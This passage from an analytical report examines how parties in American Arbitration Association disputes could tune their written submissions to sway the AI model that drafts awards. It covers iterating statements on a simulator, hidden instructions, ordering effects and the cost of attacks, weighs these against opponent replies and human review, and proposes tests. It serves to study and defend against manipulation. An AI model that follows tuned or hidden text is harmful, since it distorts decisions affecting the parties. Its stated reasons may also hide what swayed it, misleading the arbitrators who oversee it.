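The order in which a model cites texts also doesn't show which side it accepts, because it could cite an argument first and then reject it. Nimase and colleagues used some of these debate texts in GEO-Bench too, but they replaced the original questions with a generic request, so their results don't show which side a model would accept either.

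### A service in which a model drafts the decision

In arbitration, two sides agree to have a private arbitrator decide their dispute instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large US not-for-profit, opened a service called the AI Arbitrator in November 2025. According to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the service began with two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, and both parties must agree to use it.

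The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its website set out the process:

1. The claimant submits its arguments, evidence and legal authority. The respondent has ten business days to answer, and the claimant then has ten more to reply. The respondent can reply again only if it has made a counterclaim.
2. The model summarizes the submissions, and the parties check and comment on the summaries.
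3. The model analyzes the key issues, and a human arbitrator reviews the analysis.
4. The model drafts an award, which is the decision with brief reasons. The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and then signs it.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the service's main web page, stresses that a human always decides the case. But under the rules, both parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, so the arbitrator receives it before the award is final.

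The table lists seven conditions that could make tuned text more or less effective in a dispute than in a shop. The effects in the last column are inferred from experiments on products and web pages, not disputes.

| Condition | Shopping assistant | AI Arbitrator | Effect on tuned text in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parties | Often ten or more | Two | More effective if one side tunes, little net gain if both do |
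| Certain to be read | No | Yes | More effective |
| Rehearsal | Any vendor can query the assistant | The AAA offers a simulator | More effective |
| Other side sees and answers | Not before the buyer gets an answer | Yes | Less effective, mainly for false claims |
| Checkable facts | Product data, reviews and other websites | Only what the parties submit | Less effective where documents settle the point |
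| Penalties for falsehood | Rarely reach a vendor | Can reach a named party | Less effective for lies, no change for true text |
| Human review | None before the buyer sees the answer | Before every award | Less effective, by an unknown amount |

### Two parties and a guaranteed reader

Most vendors' text never reaches the model. In the earlier shop example, raising the citation rate from 20% to 30% therefore added only four citations per 1,000 answers. If every answer involved a search that retrieved the shop's page, the same improvement would add 100.

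In a dispute, both steps are certain because the AI Arbitrator reads what each party files. Martinez notes that most GEO experiments start from text the model already has, so in this respect they resemble a dispute more than a shop. But the model summarizes the submissions before it drafts anything, so some of the tuned wording may be lost.

A disputant can also have a stronger incentive to attack the model than a vendor does, because it has to beat one rival instead of many and much more money may depend on the result. If a builder claims $80,000, raising its chance of winning by one percentage point is worth $800, which is more than Hu's highest estimate of the cost of an attack, $450. Few vendors could justify spending that much on a single answer.

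If both sides tune their text equally well, the advantage should largely cancel out, much as product gains shrink when everyone adopts the same method. Even between evenly matched parties, though, the model could decide wrongly when the side with the weaker case happens to have the better-tuned text. The parties may also be unevenly matched. Some evidence suggests that models prefer text written by models, which would disadvantage a party that writes its own statement, but the debate results show at most a small benefit from fluent writing.

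Lawyers have already started to adapt their submissions. The law firm Dechert advises parties to organize them "with AI readability in mind", using clear headings, logically ordered exhibits and concise statements. This advice is harmless and may help the model summarize a case correctly. Following it probably won't win a case, because dividing a product review into sections had little effect on which review a model cited first.

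### Rehearsing before a simulated arbitrator

The strongest of the fifteen methods in GEO-Bench was search that uses feedback from the deployed system. A party in arbitration could not search this way if it saw the model's response only once, in the final award. But in March, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator that uses "the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator". One party uploads materials for both sides and receives a simulated decision, with no human arbitrator involved.

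The product page for the American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator* gives August as the launch date and presents the tool as a way to test strategies and evaluate a case. An honest party could use it to learn that its case is weak and settle early. But a party could also submit several versions of its statement and keep the one that does best, as tree search does with product text.

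The simulator also shows the user which issues the model has identified and explains its conclusion on each, which is more informative than a product's rank. Relevance strongly affected the models in Wan and colleagues' experiment, so a party might gain just by learning how the model frames the dispute and organizing its statement around those issues.

A disputant also knows the question and its opponent in advance, while a vendor has to guess the buyer's request and the competing pages. The disputant's main uncertainty is what the opponent will write. A statement tuned against a weak imitation of the other side's case could do badly against the real one, much as token sequences failed under unfamiliar prompts. The human arbitrator may also disagree with the model. Researchers could measure the value of rehearsal by tuning a statement on the simulator and then testing it against a reply someone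 else wrote independently.

### An opponent who can reply

A vendor can praise its product without any competitor replying before the buyer sees the recommendation. In the AAA's process, the opposing party has a strong reason to look for false claims and hidden instructions, and can report them to the model and the human arbitrator. Blatant manipulation is therefore much riskier there than on a product page.

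A reply may be less effective against subtler tuning. In SafeGEO, Gemma often recommended a flawed product even when its own answer identified the flaw, so pointing out a fact is not always enough to change a model's choice. An opponent can also explain why the fact should decide the case, but neither SafeGEO nor the experiment on conflicting pages included such a reply.

The order of submissions could also matter. The claimant writes first and, unless there is a counterclaim, also writes last. On both models, putting a debate text first in the context raised it by more places than any rewrite did. This doesn't show that the AI Arbitrator favors claimants, because its model and prompt may work differently. The AAA could check by rerunning the same cases with the submissions reordered to see whether the draft award changes.

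### Facts, penalties and the human arbitrator

Many construction disputes depend on contracts, invoices and dated messages. If an invoice shows that a builder was paid, confident wording shouldn't persuade a model otherwise. The product evidence somewhat supports this. Assistants usually reported one firm's regulatory penalty even though the firm had bought favorable articles, and telling models to check claims against the evidence reduced recommendations of flawed products.

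But that check did not eliminate the flawed recommendations. Under the rules of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), the model and the human arbitrator also consider only what the parties submit, so neither should look for missing documents. If one side leaves out an unfavorable email and the other doesn't have it, the record will be incomplete. Tuned text probably has the most influence on questions that documents can't settle, such as whether a delay was reasonable. The AAA limits this risk by excluding cases with complex factual issues for now, according to its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (October 2025).

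Lying is also riskier for a disputant than for most vendors. The rules require parties and their representatives to behave honestly, and the AAA may stop administering a case, or related cases, if they don't. A US court can also set aside an award that a party obtained by fraud. These penalties should deter invented evidence, but they don't apply to a true statement that a party has rewritten twenty times to suit the model. A dishonest respondent may also welcome having the case stopped, because that delays the claim.

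Human review is the biggest difference from shopping, and its effect is the hardest to estimate. A careful arbitrator can reject an argument that influenced the model. But the arbitrator starts from the model's analysis and draft, which may influence their view. The award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback, and the AAA reports savings of at least 35% in cost and 20% to 25% in time. If some of those savings come from arbitrators spending less time on each case, the arbitrators may be less likely to notice that tuned text has influenced the draft.

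The parties can't fully correct for this because they never see the issue analyses or the draft award. A party can object if the model misstates its claim, but not if the model gives too much weight to the other side's wording. The arbitrator may also miss this, since a model's stated reasons don't always show what influenced it.

The AAA could test the human review on closed cases. It could reword one side's statement without changing the facts or exhibits, have the model draft a new award, and give the original and new drafts to different arbitrators. Comparing the drafts, and then the final awards, would show how much the wording influenced the model and how much of that influence remained after human review.
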